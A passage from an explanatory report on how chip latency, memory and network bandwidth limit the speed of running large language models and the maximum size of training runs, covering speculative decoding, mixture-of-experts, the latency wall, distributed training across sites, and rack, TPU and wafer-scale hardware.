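Speculative decoding shortens the chain of dependent passes. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which is possible because they are all available at once, like the tokens of a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first mistake and replaces the mistaken one with its own, so every pass produces at least one token and the quality does not suffer.

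Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each guess has a 70 percent chance of being right. Each pass of the large model then yields 2.8 tokens on average. If drafting a token takes 5 percent as long as a pass of the large model, the two models together generate text 2.3 times as fast as the large model alone.

Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic, some of it for tokens that the large model rejects. When a model is run for speed, this makes almost no difference because the arithmetic units are idle anyway, and Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding can double the speed at no extra cost. With large batches the arithmetic units are busy, and the advantage shrinks. The small model also has to be trained and takes up memory. NVIDIA trained one for Llama 4 Maverick, which together with other software improvements made the model four times as fast on the same type of chip.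 The gain depends on how predictable the text is, so it is probably smallest in the most difficult parts of a chain of reasoning.

### Using part of the model for each token

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, in most of its layers, and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 experts per layer and selects eight. The chips need to read only the selected ones, so the time per token depends on the active parameters rather than the total. Sankaralingam gives these calculated speeds for one user:

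| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Tokens per second, 8 chips | Tokens per second, 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 402 billion | all | 80 | 780 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 694 billion | 61 billion | 522 | 2,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 43 billion | does not fit | 2,600 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116 billion | 5 billion | 3,200 | 5,000 |

Kimi K2 has two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3 405B but is more than three times as fast. A model can therefore grow without slowing down if the added parameters are mostly inactive. But when chips have fewer parameters to read, they spend a larger share of their time waiting, so adding chips helps less. Running GPT-OSS-120B on 16 times as many chips makes it only 1.6 times as fast.

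Patel and Singh point out that all the experts have to stay in memory whether or not a token needs them, and that sending each token to the right experts takes time. Davies and colleagues allow 0.8 µs per layer for this routing. Some experts also receive more work than others, and a layer cannot finish until its busiest expert does. Davies and colleagues calculate that with 64 requests in a batch, the busiest expert in DeepSeek-V3 handles three times the average load.

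Sharing the chips among many users also undoes part of the saving, because different requests need different experts. If 32 requests each choose eight of 256 experts at random, they need 64 percent of the experts between them. The chips then have to read most of the layer, but that one read serves all 32 requests.

### Fewer bytes and fewer waits

Storing each weight in fewer bits also leaves less data to read. Patel and Singh report that some methods compress weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Going from 16 bits to four should make reading four times as fast, if the software can unpack the weights quickly enough. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured this for a single user on NVIDIA's L4, a small graphics processor. One step took 62.3 ms with 16-bit weights, and 59.4 and 45.2 ms with two common four-bit methods. A third four-bit method, with software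 tuned to that type of chip, took 17.4 ms, which is close to the expected gain.

A model's design affects how often its chips have to wait. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman found in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* that models of the same size can differ in latency by a factor of up to 3.5. Running the two main parts of each layer at the same time, as Google did in its PaLM models, can reduce the number of synchronizations per layer from four to two. In Erdil's toy model, this would raise the top speed of Llama 3 405B from 127 to 197 tokens per second. But the second part of each layer then can't use the first part's result.

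### Keeping the weights on the chip

Davies and colleagues also consider a chip that keeps the weights in 512 megabytes of its own memory, which it reads at 117 terabytes per second. Llama 3 405B would need almost 800 of these chips, compared with five of the standard ones. They assume that at most 128 chips can share a layer, so the chips would have to form a pipeline of several groups. By the formula, each token would take 27 µs of reading and 567 µs of synchronization, which gives about 1,700 tokens per second. The model would run only 2.3 times as fast as on standard chips, even though the memory is 29 times as fast. They also found that such chips are nearly ten times less cost-effective than ordinary ones when users are content with lower speeds.

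Ordinary chips can spend less time waiting if they fetch the next layer's weights into their small on-chip memory while they synchronize, provided the weights fit. One layer of Llama 3 405B takes up 3.2 gigabytes, so 65 chips with 50 megabytes of on-chip memory each could hold it together. If reading and synchronization overlapped completely, 128 chips would need 0.79 ms per token instead of 1.36 ms. Overlapping them takes careful programming, and both Erdil and the NVIDIA study leave it out of their formulas.

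Faster memory also strengthens the case for smaller machines. With ordinary memory, 128 chips are faster than eight even if each synchronization takes the 128 chips 10 µs and the eight only 0.2 µs. With memory 30 times as fast, by the formula, the eight chips are faster once each synchronization takes the larger machine more than about 1.2 µs. But if that memory is on the chips, eight of them hold only 4 gigabytes, about a hundredth of the size of Llama 3 405B.

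## Training a model: how delay limits the size of a run

Training a language model is also a chain of dependent steps, each of which updates the model's weights. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through all the layers in order and measure how badly the model predicts each token. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and work out how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The result is the gradient, which has one number for each weight. The chips use it to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The next update starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until this one is complete.

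Training is easier to divide among chips than generating text because all the training text already exists, so the chips can process millions of tokens at once within an update. Around 16,000 chips took about two months to train Llama 3 405B, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. But the updates still have to happen one after another, and the more chips share an update, the less work each can do between messages.

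### How chips share an update

Tensor and pipeline parallelism work the same way in training as in a running model. Training also allows data parallelism, in which each group of chips has a copy of the whole model and processes a different share of the batch.

| Method | What the chips divide | What they exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients for all the weights | Once per update |
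| Tensor parallelism | The weights within each layer | Partial sums | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | The output of one group of layers | At each boundary between groups |

Mixture-of-experts models allow a fourth method, which puts different experts on different chips and sends each token to the right chips in every layer.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data, but it can leave chips idle. If a pipeline has P stages and the whole batch goes through in one piece, only one stage works at a time. Developers therefore cut the batch into m smaller pieces that follow each other through the pipeline. The share of time that each stage spends idle is then

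(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With eight stages, the chips are idle 88 percent of the time if the batch is kept whole and 18 percent if it is split into 32 pieces. A newer schedule can eliminate this idle time by postponing calculations that no other stage depends on.

Large runs combine the methods. Training Falcon-180B used 64 copies of the model, each divided into eight pipeline stages of eight chips, for a total of 4,096 chips. As clusters grow, it is usually best to increase all three numbers, because the traffic from any one method would otherwise become too heavy.

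### The latency wall

However many chips a developer has, a training run can't finish before its chain of updates does. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) used this to calculate the largest possible run. The condition is

number of updates × shortest time per update ≤ length of the run

The number of updates is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size b, also measured in tokens. A rule of thumb derived from DeepMind's Chinchilla model is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of computing. A model with N parameters then needs about 20N / b updates.

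The shortest time per update depends on the number of layers L. The paper simplifies each layer to two matrix multiplications, which have to happen once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. If each takes at least a time t, an update takes at least 4 × L × t. Putting these together gives

N ≤ (length of run × b) / (80 × L × t)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a three-month run, a model with 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens. They set t at 9 µs, which covers the 4.5 µs minimum they measured for a multiplication on an A100 and a similar delay for the network. The shortest update then takes 3.6 ms, so 2.2 billion updates fit into three months, enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters.

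Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 120 × N^2 in total. The largest possible run is therefore about 2 × 10^31 FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part). The paper rounds this to 10^31 in its summary and calls it the latency wall. Epoch AI gets 400 trillion parameters and 2 × 10^31 FLOP from the same formula with 120 layers.

The wall is very sensitive to its inputs. Halving t allows twice as many parameters, which need twice as much text, so the largest run becomes four times as big. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be off by a factor of 10 to 100. If every exchange took the 30 µs that Epoch AI reported for one mode of NVIDIA's standard software, the wall would be 15 times lower. If the only delay were the 1.5 µs a signal needs to cross a 300 m building, the wall would be 36 times higher.

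Extending a run from three months to nine would also raise the size limit ninefold. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms and get a better model by the same date.

Developers would run out of power and money before they reached the limit set by delay. Even at full speed, a run of 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP would take about 3 billion H100s three months, and at 700 watts each they would draw about 2 trillion watts. Even a smaller run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

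### Why the batch cannot grow without limit

The simplest way to shorten the chain is to use a larger batch of text for each update. The gradient from a small batch is noisy because the batch is only a sample of the text the model should learn from. Doubling a small batch makes the gradient more accurate, so the developer can change the weights by about twice as much and needs half as many updates. Once the gradient is accurate, adding more text does little to reduce the number of updates.

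McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018:

progress per update = greatest possible progress / (1 + c/b)

The constant c is the critical batch size, at which each update makes half the greatest possible progress. To reach the same result, a batch ten times that size needs 45 percent fewer updates but 5.5 times as much text and arithmetic.

Better models have a larger critical batch size because it takes more text to detect their remaining errors. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from this that the critical batch size grows with roughly the cube root of the number of parameters. Developers have also been adding layers at a similar rate as models grow. The latency wall depends on the ratio of batch size to number of layers, which the paper treats as constant because the two trends nearly cancel.

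### When the chips start to wait

Long before a run reaches the size limit set by delay, its chips begin to spend much of their time waiting. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 100 times as much computing in total, so it needs about 100 times as many chips to finish in three months. But if the batch stays the same, each update takes only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip gets about a tenth of the work per update.

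As when running a model, cutting the work into smaller blocks reduces the arithmetic faster than it reduces the data that chips must exchange. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that on a server with eight H100s, the arithmetic and the exchange take equally long when the block is about 26,000 weights wide. With a narrower block, the exchange takes longer. For the older A100, the width is about 17,000, because NVIDIA tripled the speed of arithmetic from the A100 to the H100 but only doubled the speed of the network.

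The paper's full simulation searches for the fastest way to divide a three-month run among the chips. It sets the threshold at the point where the chips fall below 80 percent of the speed a single chip can sustain.

| Chip | Threshold for ordinary models (FLOP) | Threshold for mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |

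The paper's summary gives the threshold as about 10^28 FLOP, and Epoch AI gives 2 × 10^28. A developer can exceed it by buying more chips and accepting lower utilization. The simulation leaves out chip failures, so real thresholds are probably somewhat lower.

Bandwidth is the main cause of the waiting at this size. If latency were the only problem, chips could stay busy up to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, a ninth of the wall. They can't stay busy all the way to the wall because a full pipeline has to process at least 2L pieces of the batch per update. Each chip does six multiplications per piece, which makes 12L multiplications in a row instead of the minimum of 4L. An efficient update therefore takes three times as long as the fastest one, which makes the largest efficient run nine times smaller.

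By this estimate, even old hardware could have trained large models. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) applied the same model to the GTX 580, the graphics card used in 2012 to train the image-recognition system AlexNet. They found that 16 million of these cards could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in three months at good utilization, though they had to guess some of the card's delays. The cards would have cost about $5 billion.

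Training runs were still well below the thresholds in 2025. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies that Grok 4, the largest run known when the article appeared, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a fortieth of the H100 threshold and less than a ten-thousandth of the wall. The largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, they would reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026 and the H100 threshold around the end of 2027. These figures extrapolate the trend and are not estimates for any particular 2026 model.

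### Ways past the limits

Better hardware helps most if latency and bandwidth improve together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements to a cluster of H100s:

| Change to the cluster | Threshold for ordinary models (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 |
| All latencies ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVIDIA's fastest links between all chips, not only within a server | 4 × 10^29 |
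| Both | 5 × 10^31 |
| Latencies ten times shorter and unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 |

They think anything like present technology could cut latency by at most about tenfold, because the response time of a chip's own memory is already a sizeable fraction of what would remain. Epoch AI adds that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of performance.

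Developers could also make models wider, with fewer layers. Halving the number of layers while keeping the same number of parameters would raise the wall fourfold, if the model remained as capable. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much a model's shape affects its capability.

Training on less text would also shorten the chain, but it would produce a worse model for the same amount of computing. Developers have instead been training on more text, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. Epoch AI mentions recent open models trained on up to 480 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, the wall for an ordinary model would drop to about 10^30 FLOP if the batch size stayed the same.

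But the batch size would probably grow, and this looks like the most promising way past the limits. Several studies suggest that the critical batch size grows faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it grows with the amount of training text to the power of 0.47. According to Epoch AI, this would raise the H100 threshold from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. An earlier study from DeepSeek found even faster growth, which would raise the threshold to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because many of the models in the study were trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

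In 2025, Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with about the square root of the amount of training text, which is close to Zhang and colleagues' result. Batches have also grown in practice. DeepSeek-V3 trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, 16 times the batch size used in the latency wall calculation. For an ordinary model with 100 layers, a batch that large would raise the latency wall about 250-fold.

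The studies differ less on how fast the critical batch grows than on its size. For 2,000 trillion tokens of text, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch of about 280 million tokens, while Epoch AI gets 1.1 billion by extrapolating from work by Bergsma and colleagues. Both are far larger than any batch the researchers could test.

### One run across 23 sites

With large batches, each update takes long enough for distant data centres to share a training run. Epoch AI examined whether 23 sites in the eastern United States could together train a model using 10 gigawatts (GW), about as much as all the NVIDIA AI chips installed by the end of 2024 needed. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre would connect the sites.

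The sites would have about 3.7 million chips. At 30 percent of their peak speed, the chips would take 100 days to complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI imagines a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs 1.8 million updates, so each can take 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. The shortest possible update for a model with 100 layers takes less than a thousandth of that.

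The sites would use data parallelism, so they would need to exchange gradients only once per update. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. Sending the gradients would take much longer, because they consist of 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or 1.15 million gigabits. Epoch AI assumes links that carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Over these links, sending the gradients would take about 190 milliseconds. The whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of the time for an update. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

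Distance hardly matters in this plan. With one update as the step, the delay ratio S is 0.005. If the ring went all the way round the Earth, a signal would take 200 milliseconds to travel round it, and the exchange would still take only about 8 percent as long as an update. Tensor parallelism between the sites would be impractical, because a model with 100 layers needs about 400 exchanges in a row per update, which would add nearly 10 seconds of waiting even on the 4,800 km ring.

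Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. It still expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get enough power, because a run over many sites is harder to manage and needs permits in many places.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. With a batch of 280 million tokens, the size Zhang and colleagues' formula gives, each update would last only 1.2 seconds, and the exchange would take about 18 percent as long. Faster links or overlapping the exchange with computation could reduce the loss. Epoch AI also assumes that the chips within each site can work together efficiently, which is the problem Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's thresholds describe.

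### Synchronizing less often

One exchange of gradients for Epoch AI's model would take 32 hours over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection. Sites with slow connections therefore have to exchange data less often or send less each time.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train its own copy of the model for a number of updates, H, before synchronizing. Each site then calculates how much its weights have changed since the last synchronization. The sites average these changes and treat the average as a gradient for one larger update to the shared model. This update has momentum, so it partly continues in the direction of previous ones. Momentum gives much better models than simply averaging the copies. The sites send about 1/H as much data as they would if they synchronized after every update.

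But the copies drift apart in the meantime. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that a larger H makes the result worse because the average movement is a poorer match for what the sites would have done if they had stayed synchronized.

DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once and makes every site wait for the slowest. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, describes a method that also lets the copies train at different speeds. A central program collects fragments from whichever copies are ready, gives more weight to copies that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. In the team's experiments, the copies sent one of 24 fragments after each update, and merging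 and returning it could take as long as two updates.

This also helps because large machines break down more often. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In ordinary data parallelism, each failure interrupts the whole cluster. In the team's simulations, such a cluster did useful work only 58 percent of the time, even if it could carry on without the broken parts. With eight independent copies, the figure was 88 percent, because each failure interrupted only one copy.

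Quality did not drop noticeably. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests when trained with eight independent copies and 70.1 with ordinary training. On image tests, it scored 58.8 and 58.7. Ordinary models with up to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The team ran these experiments on thousands of chips and only simulated the failures of a larger cluster. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of just 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

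Some waiting was still necessary. In a test with chips of different speeds, the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text and from 37.6 to 25.7 on images when the central program merged the fragments as soon as one copy was ready. When the program waited briefly for other copies to catch up, the scores returned to about their original level, and no chips stood idle.

The largest model trained over the internet, according to its developers, has 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with the hardware could join. The participants used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that also compresses the data they send each other. They synchronized after every 30 updates and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, rounded to 2 bits each. They kept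 the rest and added it to what they had to send next time. This reduced the data each participant sent per synchronization from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

The model scores 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scores 80.6 to Llama 2's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues note that the models also differ in their training text and methods, so the comparison can't show how much the rare synchronization reduced quality.

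Small experiments suggest that error rises with the number of copies. In *SPICE* (2026), a model with 134 million parameters trained with SparseLoCo had an error of 3.27 with the fewest copies and 3.42 with the most. For a model with 551 million parameters, the error rose from 2.71 to 2.78.

All of these runs were far smaller than the largest ones in data centres. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The results show that slow connections are no obstacle at that size, but not that hundreds of copies of a much larger model would train equally well.

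Synchronizing the copies of a model only rarely does not remove the latency wall either. Each copy still has to make its updates one after another, and each update requires a forward and a backward pass through every layer. The method would shorten this chain of sequential steps only if many separate copies could make good use of more text per step than a single model trained with a very large batch.

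### Reinforcement learning and generated data

Developers now use part of their computing power for work that needs much less synchronization. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Models also generate text for other models to learn from. Epoch AI considers both kinds of work easier to spread across many machines than ordinary training on existing text.

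This is because the attempts do not depend on each other. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds, during which the chips working on it need no messages from other sites. They then send back a few tens of kilobytes of text. Even from the other side of the Earth, signal travel adds only 0.1 seconds to those 200. The only large transfer is the new weights. For Llama 3 405B at one byte per weight, this would take about 11 minutes over a 5-gigabit-per-second link, but the chips can keep working with slightly outdated weights while they wait. Chips that generate text for later training don't need regular weight updates.

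Reinforcement learning still involves a long sequence of steps, because each token in an attempt depends on the ones before it. In each round, the model makes a set of attempts and learns from them before starting the next set. If each attempt takes a million tokens at 50 tokens per second, a three-month run has time for only about 400 rounds. At 1,000 tokens per second, it would have time for nearly 8,000. Extra sites allow more attempts per round but don't shorten the rounds. Rounds take longer with larger models, which generate tokens more slowly.

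## Machines in use: racks, wafers and clusters across several sites

Companies that build AI machines put the parts that exchange data most often closest together. They combine chips into packages, packages into racks, racks into buildings and buildings into regional clusters. Each level has more chips than the one below it, but the links between its parts are slower.

NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 graphics processing units (GPUs). Each GPU is a package of two large dies with 288 gigabytes of memory beside them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The bandwidths below come from NVIDIA's specification, and a dash means no figure is available. The widths are rough estimates. The times are for signals that take 78 picoseconds per millimetre inside the package and travel at the speed of light in fibre outside it.

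| Level | Width | GPUs | Time for a signal to cross | Bandwidth per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip (one die) | 3 cm | half of one | 2.3 ns | – |
| Package | 6 cm | 1 | 5 ns | 19.2 TB/s (to its memory) |
| Rack | 2 m | 72 | 10 ns | 3 TB/s |
| Building | 300 m | 40,000 | 1.5 µs | 0.45 TB/s |
| Region | 1,000 km | up to 960,000 | 5 ms | – |

The building is NVIDIA's design for a 100-megawatt data centre. The 960,000 GPUs are the most that Google Cloud supports on its Virgo network, which can span several data centres. At the same power per GPU as NVIDIA's design, these GPUs would need 2.4 gigawatts.

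NVIDIA's specification doesn't list latencies, but actual latencies are longer than these crossing times. Davies and colleagues give 1.5 µs for a synchronization, which is 150 times as long as a signal takes to cross the rack, so distance causes less than 1 percent of the delay within a rack. It causes most of the delay between cities.

The rack is a little slower than the one NVIDIA announced in January 2026. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of link bandwidth per GPU for the announced rack. Each of the current rack's GPUs does training arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation, but its memory is only 2.4 times as fast and its links are only 1.7 times as fast.

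### Why the tightly linked group fits in a rack

Inside the rack, every GPU has a cable to every switch, so a message between any two GPUs needs only two hops. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and used to design AI chips at Google, says the links that leave the rack are about an eighth as fast as those inside it (Solmaz, 2026, *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*). By NVIDIA's current figures, the links inside the rack are nearly seven times as fast as those leaving it.

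This matters most for mixture-of-experts models, because any GPU may have to send a token to an expert on any other. If an operator spreads the experts of one layer over two racks, about half of this traffic must use the slow links. Pope concludes that the size of the group limits a model's total parameters, while the cost of computing limits its active parameters.

NVIDIA uses copper for the fast links because it needs no equipment to turn electrical signals into light. But the signal in a copper cable fades over a shorter distance as the data rate rises, and at current speeds it reaches only a metre or two. Doubling the GPUs in a rack also doubles the cables to the switches, and Pope names space, weight, cooling and how sharply a cable can bend as the obstacles. In the generation after the H100, NVIDIA extended the fast links from a single server to a whole rack, which raised the number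 of GPUs they connect from eight to 72.

### What optical links change

NVIDIA uses optical links only where copper won't work, according to *Nvidia Inference* (2026). Its next rack, Kyber, will hold 144 GPUs and still use only copper inside. Another system, the NVL576, will combine eight racks of 72 GPUs into one group, with copper inside each rack and optical links between them. The Decoder reports that NVIDIA has already built a working prototype from older GPUs. A later system is to link 1,152 GPUs in the same way. The optical links use co-packaged optics, in which the parts that convert signals to light sit right beside the chip.

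Optical links let fast connections reach further, but they don't make the signal much faster, because signals in good copper cable travel about as fast as light in fibre. The extra distance hardly matters within a row of racks, since a signal crosses eight racks in a 10 m row in 50 ns.

A larger group of GPUs speeds up large models more than small ones. Suppose 72 Rubin GPUs run Llama 3 405B for one user, with 378 synchronizations per token at 1.5 µs each. By Davies and colleagues' formula, reading the weights takes 0.29 ms and synchronizing takes 0.57 ms, which allows about 1,160 tokens per second. With 576 GPUs, reading takes 0.04 ms but synchronizing still takes 0.57 ms, so the speed rises only to about 1,660 tokens per second. For a model that has to read 10 trillion parameters per token with the same number of synchronizations, the speed would rise from about 130 to 680 tokens per second.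 Optical links are therefore most useful for models too large to run quickly on one rack.

### Google's two networks

Google has for years connected groups of chips much larger than a rack, using optical links and less direct routes. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two versions of Google's latest Tensor Processing Unit, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models.

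Google connects TPU 8t chips in groups of 9,600, arranged in a three-dimensional grid. Each chip links directly only to its neighbours, and the two ends of each row are linked to form a ring. Messages between neighbours are fast, but a message to a distant chip has to pass through many others. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is 16 hops away. If Google arranges the 9,600 chips as 20 by 20 by 24, the farthest is 32 hops away. The grid suits training ordinary models, in which chips exchange most of their data with neighbours.

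Running a mixture-of-experts model requires more messages between distant chips, so Google wired the TPU 8i differently. Four chips share a board, copper cables join eight boards into a group, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups. A message between any two of the 1,024 active chips needs at most seven hops. Google claims this cuts latency by up to 50 percent for communication-heavy work. Each chip also has a circuit for adding up partial results, which makes that on-chip step up to five times faster.

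Google made the TPU 8i network faster by reducing the number of hops, which causes most of the delay, without moving the chips closer together. But the TPU 8i group is only about a ninth the size of the TPU 8t group. Linking every pair of groups directly is practical for 36 groups, but the number of links grows with the square of the number of groups.

### Clusters across several sites

Google connects these groups into larger clusters with the Virgo network. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) reports that the network links 134,000 TPU 8t chips through only two layers of switches. It also reports that latency without other traffic is 40 percent lower than on the previous network, but gives no figure in microseconds. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* puts the bandwidth at 400 gigabits per second per chip. This is 0.05 TB/s, less than a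 hundredth of the speed at which the chip reads its own memory.

Siman-Tov and Singh say that training now needs more power and space than a single data centre has. Google uses an older network called Jupiter to connect sites for very large training runs. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can combine more than a million TPU chips into a single training cluster, and algeriatech.news' *What Google Actually Announced at Next ’26* describes the chips as spread over multiple facilities.

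A million TPU 8t chips running at 30 percent of their peak speed could do about 3 × 10^28 operations in 90 days with 4-bit numbers, or about half as many with 8-bit numbers. These totals are close to the 2 × 10^28 operations at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected H100 clusters to start spending much of their time waiting. The threshold for TPUs may differ because their links are different.

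These documents describe what the network can connect, not how well a particular run went. They omit the distance between sites and the time chips spend waiting for other sites. Google claims "near-linear scaling" for the 134,000 chips on one Virgo network, but publishes no measurements with the claim. Google DeepMind's run across four regions is better documented, but the model had only 12 billion parameters.

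Siman-Tov and Singh describe two problems in large clusters. The chips finish their work at nearly the same time and then all send data at once, in bursts that last a millisecond or less. One slow chip can also hold up the whole cluster, even if it is only one rack away from the chips waiting for it. Google therefore monitors the network at intervals of less than a millisecond and uses automatic tools to find chips that have slowed down or stopped.

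### Distance or memory? Two supercomputer benchmarks

Supercomputers allow another test of how much distance slows a large machine, because operators run the same two benchmarks on many of them. HPL (High-Performance Linpack) solves a system of equations in which every unknown can affect every other. Most of its work is matrix multiplication, which does a lot of arithmetic on each number it reads. HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) solves equations in which each unknown directly affects only a few others. It does little arithmetic on each number it reads and repeatedly adds up numbers from across the whole machine.

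HPCG runs far more slowly than HPL. The table gives results for Fugaku and Frontier in quadrillions of operations per second, and the fastest HPCG speed their memory would allow.

| | Fugaku | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| HPL, measured | 442 | 1,206 |
| HPCG, limit from memory bandwidth | 27 | 21 |
| HPCG, measured | 16 | 14 |

Végh (2019), in *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing*, explains such results with Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that N processors can divide, the law implies that the machine reaches this fraction of its peak speed:

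efficiency = 1 / (N × (1 − p) + p)

Fugaku has about 7.6 million processor cores and reaches 3 percent of its peak speed on the HPCG benchmark. By this formula, a sequential share of only about 4 millionths of the work would be enough to cause such low efficiency. Végh counts as sequential everything that keeps processors from useful work, such as communication, the operating system and the travel time of signals. He concluded that supercomputers had practically reached the limit of what they could gain from adding processors.

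Most of Fugaku's performance loss on HPCG would occur even on a single processor, so blaming communication between processors is misleading. The benchmark has to fetch at least 12 bytes from memory for every two operations. Fugaku's memory chips together deliver about 163,000 TB/s, enough for 27 thousand trillion operations per second. A single processor that sent no messages to others would still reach at most 5 percent of its own peak.

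Memory bandwidth thus accounts for a factor of 16 between HPL and HPCG on Fugaku, and a factor of nearly 60 on Frontier. All other causes together, including distance, account for factors of only 1.7 and 1.5 respectively. Some of that must also come from memory, because it never quite reaches its rated speed. The gap between the benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for a limit on the size of computers.

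### Wafers and chips that keep the model in their own memory

Generating tokens for a single user, like running the HPCG benchmark, takes very little arithmetic for each byte the chip reads from memory. Some companies therefore put the memory on the chip itself.

Cerebras uses a whole silicon wafer as one chip instead of cutting it into many. Its WSE-3 is 21.5 cm wide and has about 900,000 small cores, which share 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Cerebras gives the bandwidth of this memory as 21,000 terabytes per second, 15 times that of an entire Vera Rubin rack. But the rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory beside its GPUs, 470 times as much as the wafer. Holding a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take 23 wafers, while one rack could hold 20 copies of the model.

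A wafer is fast mainly because data travels only a short distance between a core and its own memory. A message from one edge to the other passes through nearly 1,000 cores, which takes about a microsecond at one nanosecond per core. That is not much less than the 1.5 µs Davies and colleagues assume for synchronizing separate chips.

OpenAI first used these chips for a small model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the model writes more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, about 15 times as many as its predecessor. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, which it then called its most intelligent model, on Cerebras chips. This model writes up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).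 Wafers can evidently serve large models, although OpenAI does not disclose this one's size.

At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.33 ms. Wafers holding a trillion one-byte parameters in their own memory would need 0.05 ms to read them all, even if the wafers read one after another. If OpenAI keeps Sol's weights on the wafers, most of the time per token must therefore go to something else, such as arithmetic, messages within and between wafers, or work for other users.

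As a compromise between the two kinds of memory, NVIDIA sells racks of Groq 3 chips, which keep weights in on-chip memory, to work alongside Vera Rubin racks. SemiAnalysis explains that the two can split the work in each layer. The Vera Rubin GPUs handle the part that reads the users' text so far, which needs a lot of memory, and the Groq chips handle the rest. Data then has to travel to the other rack and back in every layer. If a model has 100 layers and each one-way trip takes 1 µs, the trips add 0.2 ms per token, which would limit the speed to 5,000 tokens per second. NVIDIA projects that the combination will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters.

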